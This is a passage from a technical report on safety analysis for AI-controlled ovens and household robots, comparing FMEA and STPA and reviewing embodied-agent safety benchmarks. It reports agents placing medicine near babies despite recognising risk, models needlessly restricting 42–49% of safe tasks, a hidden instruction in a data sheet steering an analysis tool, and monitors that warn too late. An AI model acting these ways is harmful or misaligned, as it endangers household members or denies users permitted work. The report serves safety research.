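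The mammography study is better evidence because the team was designing its own robot, not explaining someone else's accident. SHARD produced a requirement that nothing may bypass a request to stop, which must travel on a priority channel separate from the user interface. SHARD and STPA both led to a requirement that after any interruption the robot must check the patient's posture, its planned path and the patient's readiness before it moves again. Either requirement would have ruled out a release from another continent with nobody checking the yard. Still, a mower company may not think as hard about stopping its machine as a team whose robot holds frail patients.

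In a proper test, testers would give several teams the design documents from before an incident, without naming the incident, and record how many teams wrote the crucial entry and how high they ranked it. A manufacturer that has had a recall and keeps old design files could do this cheaply.

### The case for each method

FMEA makes good use of what an appliance maker already knows. Suppliers can say how many heating cycles a door seal survives and how many times a relay will switch, and FMEA has a place for both figures. It also requires the team to consider every part, including easily overlooked ones such as hinges and cable clamps. In the car study, component failures made up 75% of the hazards that only FMEA found, compared with 54% of those that only STPA found. FMEA's scores, even if crude, also give the team an order in which to work.

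A company that replaced FMEA with STPA would lose most of this. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that STPA does not focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of risks. A maker that finds 60 unsafe control actions but can afford to deal with only 20 would have to choose among them on some other basis, such as how badly each could hurt someone. It would also need another source of information about how seals harden and casings burn.

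STPA covers hazards that can arise without a faulty part, such as a language model sending a valid command at the wrong time. It can also include people and companies as controllers, which matters for a product that depends on another company's model and a remote support team.

STPA took about as long as FMEA in the two direct comparisons, although engineers often complain that it takes longer. Rismani and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, whichever method they used. Sulaman and colleagues estimated afterwards that their two analyses had taken about the same time. Sulaman and colleagues found it hard to trace causes and design countermeasures with STPA, while Beer found it hard to score the risks in the FMEA. All of these people had some training or experience in the methods they used. An appliance maker whose engineers know only FMEA would have to pay for STPA training, and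 their first analysis would go slowly.

### Feeding FMEA results into STPA

Sulaman and colleagues also compared the steps of FMEA and STPA and found that most correspond. Both begin with a description of the system, go on to what can go wrong and why, and end with countermeasures. Only two FMEA steps, giving each part a function and scoring the risks, have no counterpart in STPA. One team can therefore use both methods with the same drawings.

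For the oven, the team could start with the hazards and the control structure from STPA, then fill in the FMEA table as usual. For each row, it would ask which command or report the failure could make wrong. It would then use the answers in STPA's last step as possible causes of unsafe commands.

| FMEA row | Effect if the team stops there | What it adds to the STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Camera window collects grease | Blurred picture; dinner overcooks | Camera software reports "empty" with a chopping board inside, and the firmware accepts a remote start |
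| Door switch sticks closed | Oven light stays off | Firmware does not register that somebody has put something in |
| Door seal hardens | Handle gets hot; cook uses a cloth | Agent preheats the oven while a toddler is alone in the kitchen and reaches for the handle |

In the middle column, these faults lead to customer complaints, while in the right-hand column they can lead to a fire or a burnt hand. The grease and the seal belong to the materials layer, but their decay causes harm only in combination with a command from the agent. Analysts can use FMEA to find how the part decays and STPA to find when that decay can cause harm.

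Findings from the STPA also have to go back into the FMEA. The oven's door switch was added because of the STPA, so it needs its own FMEA rows. If the supplier rates the switch for 50,000 operations and the family opens the door 20 times a day, the switch would reach its rated life after 2,500 days, just under seven years. Many ovens last longer than that, so the firmware should treat a door that never seems to open as a fault.

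Even the joined analysis misses the chopping board, which is neither a part of the oven nor a controller. A simple remedy is to add rows for things people keep in or near the product, such as plastic boards, tea towels and laundry, with the temperature at which each melts or scorches.

In the car study, the two analysts found 30 hazards between them, and neither found more than 22. This is the best direct evidence for using both methods, but two independent FMEAs might also have found 30. Until somebody tests this, a small maker that can't afford both methods would do nearly as well to hire a second analyst who has not seen the first one's list.

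### Can a language model do the analysis?

Both methods require a lot of repetitive listing, which language models do quickly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose that a model carry out much of an STPA while people check the important steps. Their example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups with an interest in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, and a person decided how finely to divide them.

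Even the merged list is several times longer than the *STPA Handbook* advises. Some entries are not hazards in the Handbook's sense. For example, the lack of a central dashboard is a missing feature, not a dangerous state. Of the four hazards the paper prints, only one could plainly injure somebody: the assistant might recommend a trail during hazardous conditions. The paper uses the other three, on personalisation, monitoring and consent, to show how to design countermeasures. Any examples were acceptable there, but a busy developer facing 50 items could pass over the dangerous one in the same way.

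Hong and colleagues warn that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable, that developers may rely on the model too much, and that people without safety training may do shallower work. The paper shows that the process can list many hazards with little effort, but it doesn't show that the list includes the most important ones, because they did not compare it with an expert's.

*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* considers the same idea for a household smoke alarm. It contains a useful STPA of the alarm but no experiment with a language model. In one hazard, the alarm appears ready after a power cut although nobody has verified that it can still detect smoke. In another, repeated false alarms lead the household to disable the device. The paper warns that a long, fluent list from a language model creates an "illusion of completeness".

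It proposes checking each suggestion against an explicit model of the product. Reviewers check whether the components exist, whether the product can reach that state, whether a chain of control leads there, and whether the action would break a safety rule. If a language model suggested that the agent might open the oven door during a fire, a reviewer could delete the entry because the oven door has no motor. These checks remove false entries well, but they can't reveal hazards that the language model left out.

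*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that addresses part of this problem. A language model proposes the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each blank or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore can't skip any of the four types, but it can still leave a command out of the control structure or fill a blank badly.

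The researchers ran the tool with five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. With identical instructions, the average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. No safety engineer scored the lists, so nobody knows whether GPT-4o missed dangers or Claude Sonnet 4 added unnecessary entries. A maker that used only one of these models would not see that the count can vary fourfold between them.

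Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. The dangers they found included a report that goes out with unresolved errors, results from different model versions mixed together, and a tampered product description that steers the analysis, which someone could create by hiding an instruction in a component's data sheet. They wrote 29 rules based on these dangers and their knowledge of how such tools fail. The 21 rules that govern how the model writes an analysis raised its average score on 20 deliberately awkward requests from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

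Several things went wrong along the way:

- An early version compared the models' answers by their labels and reported total disagreement, because the models had used different names for the same controllers.
- The replacement, which compares words, still missed many matches that differed only in phrasing.
- An earlier result, in which stricter rules appeared to make the tool find more dangers in its own design, disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings.
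- One model's answers broke off in eight places, and the tool recorded these as "not applicable".

The last of these is the most worrying for a product team. The tool's log shows that the answer was cut off, but an engineer who reads only the finished table could mistake the cut-off answer for a judgement that the command is safe, so "not analysed" would be a better label.

For an oven or a robot, a language model is probably most useful as an extra analyst whose list people compare with their own. It should preferably not be the model that will run the product. A model that takes "no food" to mean "empty" when it controls the oven may make the same assumption when it analyses the oven, and the review would then miss the hazard. Past accidents are a poor test of how well a model finds hazards, because news reports about the beds and the mower may be in its training data. Manufacturers could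 run a better test with faults that they corrected before sale and never made public.

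## Testing what the learned controller does

The oven's list of unsafe control actions includes "Agent starts heating while something not meant for heating is inside". FMEA and STPA can't show whether a particular model would send that command in one in ten such situations or one in a million. For a learned controller, the nearest equivalent to testing relays until they fail is a benchmark, a fixed set of situations with a rule for scoring what the model does in each.

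LBJ-Bench (Chang and colleagues, November 2026) is the benchmark that best fits hazard analysis. Its hazards come from safety documents, and it uses the state of a simulator, rather than a reader's opinion, to determine whether harm occurred. The discussion of STPA covered Chang and colleagues' finding that models often carry out actions they label as risky.

### How LBJ-Bench works

Chang and colleagues started with guidance for assessors using the UK's Housing Health and Safety Rating System, which describes 21 kinds of hazard and their causes. They combined it with ISO/IEC Guide 50, on child safety in product standards. Both documents cover only injuries to people. Since ISO/IEC Guide 51 also counts property damage as harm, they added causes of damage from two consumer surveys, one on home-insurance claims and one on household accidents.

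This gave them 57 candidate hazards, of which they kept 17. They dropped theft and structural collapse because a robot arm on a table cannot cause them, and gas leaks, chemical burns and burning clothes because the objects in their simulator are rigid and have no temperature or contents. The remaining 17 fall under fire, contact with heat, collisions and falls, electricity, poisoning, and property damage. A manufacturer could use this list as a starting point without running the benchmark, but should also go through the 40 that the researchers removed or merged, because a hazard that is hard to simulate, such as burning clothes, can still be a real danger with a product like a heater.

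The researchers then built 91 hazardous scenes on a simulated kitchen table with a one-armed robot. Each scene has a goal, which the robot is instructed to achieve, and a harm condition. In one scene, the robot is told to put a tissue box on the stove, and the harm condition is that the box rests on a lit burner. In another, the robot must close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. In twelve safe scenes, the robot is told to do similar things with nothing at risk, such as putting a knife in an empty bowl. These scenes show whether a model avoids harm only because it refuses everything or cannot control the arm.

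In 34 of the hazardous scenes, only the camera image shows the danger. The instruction reveals it in 27 and hints at it in 30. The main results come from three rewordings of each instruction, which hide the names of dangerous objects, add an everyday excuse, or do both. The rewordings made little difference to the harm rate, which was 37.5% with the original instructions and between 35% and 41% with each kind of rewording.

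Twelve language-model agents received the camera images and replied with simple commands such as "pick", "place" and "refuse". The simulator checked the harm condition after every step and counted an episode as harmful if the condition was ever met, even if the agent then stopped. Three people watched 100 of the recordings, and their majority verdict matched the simulator's in 98.

### Recognising danger and acting on it

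Separately, the researchers showed each model the same images and instructions without giving it control of the robot, and asked whether following each instruction would be a safety risk. The table gives the results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Called the hazardous instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Failed for another reason | Caused harm | Completed the safe tasks |
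|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 87.3 | 27.3 | 35.3 | 37.4 | 61.6 |

GPT-6 Luna is the kind of cheaper model that a manufacturer might well choose for a household robot. It called nearly every hazardous instruction risky, but then caused harm in almost two thirds of the episodes. Qwen3-VL-235B had the lowest harm rate of the twelve models, but only because it rarely managed to do anything. It completed 8.3% of the safe tasks, and its harm rate would probably rise if it became more skilful.

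Across the twelve models, the harm rate was 49.7% when only the image showed the danger and 25.2% when the text stated it. The first case is the normal one in a home, because someone who asks a robot to close a microwave with a cat inside has usually not noticed the cat.

Each reply also contained a short explanation, which another language model used to sort the 1,224 harmful episodes by cause. In 48.7%, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 26.2%, it mentioned them but did not indicate any risk. One agent, for example, planned to put an object down "just left of the baby". In 16.3%, it saw a danger and tried to work around it but still caused the harm. In the remaining 8.7%, it misread the scene, for example by taking a lit stove to be off. These figures are weaker evidence than the harm rates because the agents wrote only brief explanations, after choosing their actions,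 so an agent may have noticed a candle without mentioning it.

The difference between the first and fourth columns probably overstates how well the models can identify hazards. Asking about safety prompts a model to consider it, and the instructions for controlling the robot did not mention safety. The safety question also covered only hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

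In one written test, models' main fault was too much caution. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed models pictures of robots at work and had them choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or going ahead with precautions. GPT-6 Astra approved about 1% or less of the harmful requests, but it put unnecessary restrictions on 42% of the safe tasks when it saw a single image and on 26% when it saw a sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 approved no harmful requests and unnecessarily restricted 49% of the safe tasks with a single image and 42% with a sequence. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite fault when it moved the arm in LBJ-Bench.

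A smaller study suggests that the question doesn't explain the whole difference. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave models five dangerous requests, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium power bank in water. Six models refused 72% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated arm and 18% in 612 trials with a physical one. In another simulated test, the agents received the same list of objects as in the text version, but still never refused the requests involving the burner, the power bank or a screwdriver in a toaster. In text, when told that they were controlling a robot, they had refused each of these in more than 70% of attempts.

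Models complied with the burner request in 174 runs on the physical robot, and none of their output in those runs referred to pressure, explosion or flammability. The same models' answers include these dangers when somebody asks in text. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a model's good answers in chat as evidence of how it will behave when connected to a motor.

### Why more training raised harm

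The researchers also tested vision-language-action models, which produce only movements and so have no "refuse" command. These models can decline a task only by keeping still, and almost none of them ever did. The most capable one, the released version of π0.5, caused harm in 19.0% of hazardous episodes and failed at the task in the rest. It completed 7 of 36 attempts at the safe tasks.

Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5, or trained it further, on 540 demonstrations of similar tasks. A scripted controller had recorded these in scenes without hazards, where babies, pets, power outlets and lit candles appeared only alongside harmless objects such as toy cars and fruit. After this training, π0.5 completed 14 of 36 safe attempts, and its harm rate rose to 34.6%.

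The demonstrations had taught the model how to put an object beside a baby but included no case in which it should stop, so it could also place a medicine bottle there. The results by category fit this explanation. Harm rose from 8.0% to 42.2% in the poisoning scenes and from 12.2% to 50.0% in the property scenes. It fell slightly, from 46.5% to 40.4%, in the fire scenes, where the released model already did a lot of harm. Two weaker models, π0 and OpenVLA, showed the same overall pattern of completing more safe tasks and doing more harm.

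A robot maker should therefore expect some hazards to increase when an update improves the robot's skills, even if every example in the new training data is harmless. Safety training may not prevent this. A version of π0.5 that another team had trained for safety caused harm in 20.9% of episodes, about as often as the ordinary release.

A high task success rate does not ensure safety. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that on a benchmark called SafeVLA-Bench, models with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks still broke safety rules in 18–28% of episodes.

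### Why these are not accident rates

Every hazardous scene in LBJ-Bench was designed to be dangerous. To estimate accidents in a home, a manufacturer would also need to know how often people's requests involve dangerous situations. Suppose a family gives its robot 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year, and the model causes harm in 26% of dangerous situations. If one request in a thousand involves such a situation, the family can expect about two harmful events a year. At one in 100,000, the figure is about one every fifty years. Nobody has measured this fraction, and it affects the estimate far more than the choice between the best models in the table.

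The simulator has no fire, heat or breakage, so the researchers judge harm by the positions of objects. A tissue box on a lit burner counts as harm, and it would very likely catch fire. A closed medicine bottle next to a plate of food also counts, although someone would still have to open it and mistake the contents for something else. Three people who judged all the scenes agreed that each hazardous instruction would put a person, an animal or property in danger, but they did not rate how likely or severe the injury would be.

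An agent's overall harm rate depends heavily on how many scenes of each kind the designers built. Poisoning accounts for 25 of the 91 scenes, and agents did worst there, causing harm in 61.1% of episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 caused harm in 71 of its 273 episodes, 56 of them in poisoning scenes. Without the poisoning scenes, its harm rate would fall from 26.0% to 7.6%, and GPT-6 Astra's would fall from 39.2% to 18.2%. The rate for electrical scenes was low, at 8.6%, partly because the agents seldom managed to get the tip of a tool into a socket.

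Finally, none of the hazardous tasks in LBJ-Bench can be completed safely, so the only right response is to refuse. The benchmark therefore does not measure whether a robot can find a safe way to do what was asked, which is usually possible in real homes. For example, a person asked to close a microwave with a cat in the way would move the cat first, and a person asked to put away medicine would choose a high shelf.

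Simulation may distort the results less than these choices do. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, refusals on the physical arm closely matched those in simulation when models set the gripper's target position. When models set the angle of each joint instead, they refused more often on the real robot, in 41% of trials compared with 31% in simulation. But the experiments covered only five tasks, each with a single wording, which is too few to show how well simulation results would hold across a whole house.

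### Finishing a task carefully

The tasks in *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can all be completed safely. Its 161 simulated household scenarios contain 388 risks, and the simulator checks whether the agent takes each precaution when it matters. An agent that puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes the plate afterwards fails, even though the kitchen looks fine at the end. An agent that uses the stove has to turn it off when it finishes cooking.

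GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% without missing a precaution. It took 81.5% of the precautions needed after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those needed before one, such as moving a bottle of oil away from the burner. When the researchers told it which conditions to meet, it met 91% of them. Evidently it could carry out the precautions, and it missed them mostly because it didn't notice they were necessary.

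Models newer than GPT-4o have the same difficulty. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests dangers that come from how objects are arranged, such as a heavy object resting on the one the robot has to move. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks and did 40% safely. In matched tasks without such arrangements, it completed 93% and did 65% safely.

### Judging a plan

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gives models a complete written description of a home, including which objects are hot, wet or made of metal, and uses no camera or robot arm. In one part of the benchmark, a model judges whether a single action is safe. In the other, it writes a full plan for a chore such as boiling a potato, in a home with an average of 12 potential hazards.

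Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. When given examples, guidelines and a chance to revise, it wrote plans that achieved the goal without a hazard in 78.2% of cases, its best result. Farag and colleagues conclude that recognising a danger does not ensure safe planning. Part of the drop may arise because a plan has to avoid several hazards. About 85% of those plans were free of hazards, whether or not they achieved the goal. A model that handled each of 12 independent hazards correctly 98.6% of the time would produce the same figure (0.986^12 ≈ 0.85). This explanation does not apply to LBJ-Bench, where each scene tests for a single harm.

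CAPSafe can show that a model plans badly even when it has perfect information. In a kitchen, the model would also have to detect that a pan is hot, so a good score doesn't show that it is ready to work there. Farag and colleagues state that CAPSafe does not certify readiness for use.

### Noticing danger in time

Some designs use a second model that watches the robot and stops it. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models for this job on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of robots causing harm in homes. For each video, they marked when the danger becomes visible and when it becomes too late to prevent the harm. A warning counts as well timed only if it comes at least 200 milliseconds before the second moment.

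Claude Opus 4.1 reported a hazard in 93.6% of the videos, but its warning was well timed in only 14.8%. In 66.9%, the warning came before any danger was visible, so a robot that obeyed it would have stopped for no apparent reason. Every video contains a hazard, so a monitor that always sounded the alarm would get a perfect detection score. Safe videos would be needed to measure how often a monitor interrupts harmless work.

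Pu and colleagues also built a monitor that pairs a small, fast model with a larger, slower one and responds after 3.1 seconds on average. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second covers about a metre and a half in that time, and they note that dangers in moving scenes usually develop within a second. The monitor partly makes up for the delay by reacting early, but this also produces false alarms. It might be fast enough to stop a robot carrying a knife towards a sofa, but not one whose elbow is about to hit a child.

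Most simulators hide this problem because they pause while the model computes its next action. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 54 tasks, both with this pause and without it. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 tasks with the pause and 17 without it, while Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 and 5. These scores measure whether the robot reached its goal, not whether anyone would have been hurt, but a delay that makes a robot catch a ball too late may also make it release a hot pan too late.

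### From a score to an unsafe control action

These benchmarks bear on different kinds of unsafe control action, which gives an analyst a way to sort them.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Closest test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | Put the tissue box on a lit burner | LBJ-Bench | No safe way to finish the task |
| Not given when needed | Never move the oil away from the burner | IS-Bench | Nobody else in the house moves or touches anything |
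| Too early, too late or out of order | Put food on a plate before wiping it | IS-Bench for order; Embodied First Exam for delay | Delay scores count success, not harm |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Leave the stove on after cooking | IS-Bench, in part | Hardly any tests of how long heating should last |

An overall score is too coarse for a hazard analysis. Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that tidies kitchens and plans to control it with Claude Fable 5.2. The company's STPA includes the entry "Agent puts medicine down where a small child can reach it". The nearest match in LBJ-Bench is the set of poisoning scenes, where the model caused harm in 56 of 75 episodes (74.7%). Those scenes also include cleaning products, kittens and food, so the company should look at the ones with medicine and a baby before it quotes a figure. But even the rough match rules out the argument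 that the model is sensible enough not to do this.

The recorded explanations can help with the last step of STPA, the search for causes. In 67.6% of Claude Fable 5.2's harmful episodes, the model saw some danger and went ahead. In one of them, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It was guarding against a collision when the danger was poisoning. A sharper camera would not have helped, because the model had seen the baby. The company would have to write a requirement about where medicine may go and find a way to enforce it outside the model. A reminder in the prompt lowers harm somewhat, but the model still makes the decision.

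Good scores need at least as much caution. Claude Fable 5.2 caused no harm in the 48 heat-contact episodes, which cover burns from flames, hot pans and hot water. If the episodes were independent, a model with a true harm rate of 6% would have about a 5% chance of causing no harm in any of them. But they were three rewordings of each of 16 scenes, so they were not really independent. Counting only the scenes, a harm rate as high as 17% would be compatible with the same result. The company can say it has found no evidence of this unsafe action, but not that the model will never take it.

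The company's own tests should therefore use the actual robot, with its own camera and commands. For the medicine entry, testers could put 30 different containers in the kitchen, ask the robot in several ways to tidy up, and record the height at which it lets go of each one. They should run every scene both with and without a child-sized dummy in the room, because children may come in after the robot has finished. They should also include ordinary jars, such as jam, to check that the robot still puts them away. If 300 varied and independent runs produced no failure, the company could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1% in situations like those tested. It would have to repeat the runs whenever it changed the model, and perhaps also as the agent learns from the household.

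For the countertop oven, LBJ-Bench is less direct evidence. The oven's agent doesn't see the rack, so its mistakes depend on the camera software's report as well as on the model's judgement. The test with 100 household objects from the STPA table examines the hazard much more directly. It takes little more than an afternoon, and if the firmware fails, the damage should be little more than a few melted spatulas.

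### Layers that the benchmarks leave out

All of these benchmarks focus on learned behaviour. They represent materials only in simplified form, as a position in LBJ-Bench or a written label such as "hot" in CAPSafe. Neither can represent gradual changes, such as a chopping board softening and dripping onto a heating element, so the scores don't measure whether a model allows for the time a pan takes to cool or a towel takes to scorch.

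The simulated arms also work as designed. No benchmark includes a worn gripper, a sticking door switch or a welded relay, although the robot-arm experiment with deliberate faults, described in the discussion of FMEA, shows that such tests are possible. The benchmarks omit the network layer entirely. No test drops a "stop" command, delivers it twice or sends it to a device with a similar name, and none makes the cloud server unavailable halfway through a task.

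These tests also mostly leave out people. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that in their simulation only the agent changes anything, and in LBJ-Bench every danger is present from the start. Neither would include someone who opens the oven after the camera has taken its picture. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys the field and similarly finds that safety tests for robots and other embodied agents are still concentrated in household simulators rather than in conditions like those of actual use.

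The benchmarks also test robots, while the most common arrangement in homes today is an assistant that sends commands to appliances. None of them covers an assistant that turns on a heater in an empty room at a family's request, as in the laundry example. A maker could build such a test with a real heater, a damp towel and a temperature sensor on the towel. Testers would send the assistant ordinary requests for warmth, cut the Wi-Fi after some of the "on" commands, and record how hot the towel gets. This would test the materials, actuators, network and learned behaviour together, but only for that heater, that assistant and the situations the testers thought to try.

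## Estimating combined failures and choosing safeguards

A test with one heater and one towel gives a failure rate for the situations the testers set up. To choose safeguards, a manufacturer also needs to estimate roughly how many dangerous events will occur across all homes with the product, and how many each safeguard would prevent.

### A year of commands in 100,000 homes

Suppose a company has sold 100,000 kitchen robots, and each household gives its robot 10 commands a day. The inputs below are illustrative except for the 26%, which is the measured harm rate of Claude Fable 5.2 in LBJ-Bench, whose scenes Chang and colleagues built to be dangerous. A dangerous event here is one in which the robot creates a harmful state, such as medicine within a baby's reach, whether or not an injury follows. The guard is a separate device or program that can stop a command.

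| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 100,000 homes × 10 a day × 365 days | 365,000,000 |
| Hazardous situations | 1 command in 10,000 | 36,500 |
| Dangerous events without a guard | Model causes harm in 26% of these situations | 9,490 |
| Dangerous events with a guard | Guard fails 1% of the time | 95 |
| The same, with a blind spot | Guard never acts in 5% of the events | 565 |

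The last result is the sum of 475 events in the blind spot (5% of 9,490) and 90 that the guard misses elsewhere (1% of the other 9,015). If *b* is the share of events in the blind spot and *f* is the guard's failure rate elsewhere, the fraction that gets through is:

b + (1 − b) × f = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

The figure of 565 depends on a guess about how often commands meet hazardous situations, so it is not a forecast. Whatever that frequency is, a guard that failed in 1% of its tests lets through 6% of the events in use, because the tests did not include the situations in which it never acts.

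Making the guard more reliable outside its blind spot hardly helps. Cutting its failure rate there from 1% to 0.1% leaves 484 events a year, and eliminating those failures entirely would still leave 475. Halving the blind spot instead leaves 330. The company's engineers should therefore spend their time looking for more cases like the chopping-board fire, in which the thermal fuse was working properly but nothing triggered it.

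### When safeguards fail together

A company might add a second guard that also fails 1% of the time and multiply the two rates to estimate that only one event in 10,000, or about one a year, would get past both. But if both guards rely on the same camera software and neither reacts to plastic, about 475 events a year would still get past them. A much cruder second guard that worked differently would do better. If it caught only 90% of events, but caught plastic as reliably as everything else, it would cut the 565 events a year that get past the first guard to about 56.

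The July 2026 draft of ISO 12100, the general international standard on designing safe machinery, defines common-cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) reproduces the definition. It is too narrow for household products, because several safeguards can also be inactive together although none has failed. An analyst should look for any event or condition that defeats several safeguards at once.

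Some shared causes of failure are easy to find once someone looks for them. Grease on a camera window misleads both the agent and any monitor that uses the picture. A power cut can disable a lock, its alarm and the router together. One firmware update can remove an oven's temperature limit and its time limit. A resident who ignores messages from the app will miss both a warning and a request for confirmation.

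Yearly averages don't show the danger of the worst common cause, a stolen credential that works on every device, as Yarbo's shared password did. Spread over a year, 565 events in 100,000 homes are one or two a day, each in a different house. Someone with such a credential can send the same command to all 100,000 homes in one evening. If the product were an oven and one in 200 had something inside that could burn, 500 homes would be in danger at the same time. The guard's 1% failure rate would no longer apply, because the intruder could switch the guard off first or choose a command that it does not catch. An outage like Eight Sleep's can also affect a whole fleet without any intruder.

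The company should therefore estimate both the yearly total and how many homes a single event could reach. Separate credentials for each device and a cap on how many devices one account can command in a minute both reduce the number of homes a single event can reach. Safeguards wired into the product still work when the intruder's command arrives, although they don't block the command itself.

### How many clean tests it takes

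The guard's failure rate has to come from tests, and so does any claim that the agent is safe enough without a guard. If a product causes harm with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a harmful event, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials. At one minute per trial, one robot running continuously would take nearly six years. A single harmful event would raise the requirement to about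 4.7 million trials.

Testers can save time by testing the product only in hazardous situations. For the expected number of dangerous events in the example to be below one a year, the product must fail in fewer than one in 36,500 of these situations. Showing this takes about 110,000 trials without a failure. The result then depends on the guess that one command in 10,000 is given in a hazardous situation.

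The company can multiply the failure rates of the agent and the guard only if the two fail independently, which separate tests cannot show. Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure show that the agent fails less than once in a thousand, and another 3,000 show the same for the guard. Multiplying the results would give a combined rate of one in a million after 6,000 trials instead of three million, but the failures might not be independent. The company therefore has to test the guard in situations in which the agent has already gone wrong. The 1,224 harmful episodes that Chang and colleagues recorded would be a good place to start.

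The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. If the outcome depends mainly on the kitchen, three million runs in 1,000 simulated kitchens may provide little more information than 1,000 independent trials, and the upper limit would then be about 0.3%.

Representative scenes are even harder to get. Testers can only build the situations they think of, which often leave out the dangerous ones in a real home. Products already in use would supply realistic scenes, and 100,000 households produce three million commands in three days. But this would make the households test subjects, and a log of commands does not record whether a towel scorched. The calculation is invalid for attacks, because an attacker keeps trying inputs until one works.

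For these reasons, no realistic number of tests will show that a learned controller alone is safe enough to run an oven. It is easier to show that the safeguards around the controller keep the oven safe whatever the controller does.

### Safer design comes first

ISO 12100 ranks safeguards in order of preference. Keyence's *3-step Method* explains that designers should first make the machine itself safer, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for the user. In an earlier edition, ISO (2003) justified this order by noting that features built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas even "well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions.

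The order matters for ordinary cookers too. LG recalled about 500,000 electric ranges in February 2025 because people or pets could turn on the front knobs by brushing against them, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2025). *LG Recalls 500,000 Electric Ranges After Fires and Pet Deaths* reports that chopping boards, tea towels and post left on the hob had caught fire, and that three dogs died. The commission counted 338 accidental activations across ten manufacturers from 2018 to the end of May 2024. CBS News reports that two of these were fatal and 31 caused other injuries.

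LG's remedy was a warning label and instructions for using a control lock already on the range. Samsung, which recalled ranges with the same problem, sent out free knob locks or covers, which are one step higher in the ISO order. A knob that turns only after someone pushes it in would rank higher still, because nobody has to fit a cover or remember to use a lock.

#### Limits on force and speed

For a robot, safer design mostly means less mass, less speed and weaker motors. 1X's household humanoid NEO, for example, weighs 30 kg, has a soft covering from head to toe, and moves its joints with tendons (Oitzman, 2025, *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*). The company says the tendons make NEO's movements compliant, meaning that they give way under pressure.

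Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 30 kg robot moving at one metre per second carries 15 joules. Halving the speed cuts this to about 4 joules. If the robot also carries its rated load of 25 kg, the energy at one metre per second rises to 27.5 joules. Oitzman gives no top speed or maximum force, and an analyst would need both.

The same robot can lift 70 kg, which takes a force of nearly 700 newtons. Padding spreads a blow over a larger area, but it gives much less protection to a hand that the arm presses against a worktop. It also doesn't prevent scalds if the robot drops a pan of boiling water. A lower force limit would help with the trapped hand but not with the scalds.

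#### Limits on heat

A heated bed can still be useful with a lower maximum temperature. This safeguard is less suitable for an oven, because a limit high enough to cook lasagne at 200 °C would not protect a board that melts at about 130 °C.

The maker could remove remote starting, which would eliminate the agent's part in the hazard, but some customers bought the oven for that feature. As a compromise, the maker could hold every remote start at 100 °C until someone at the oven allows a higher temperature. This would save part of the waiting time, and a board on the middle rack would probably survive. The maker would also have to shield the element, which is hotter than the air and might destroy a board touching it.

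### Fuses, stops and lost connections

The maker of a thermal fuse can measure its failure rate by testing thousands of samples. But that rate does not cover fires like the chopping board's, in which a working fuse stays closed.

Sensors that detect more specific problems also have gaps. June's planned cut-off for empty ovens would not have stopped the heating for one customer, who had put potatoes in the oven to cook later. Hearn reports that the customer found them burnt to cinders the next morning, with the oven set to 425 °F (about 220 °C). A limit on how long the oven may heat without anyone touching the controls would have worked both for the potatoes and for an empty oven.

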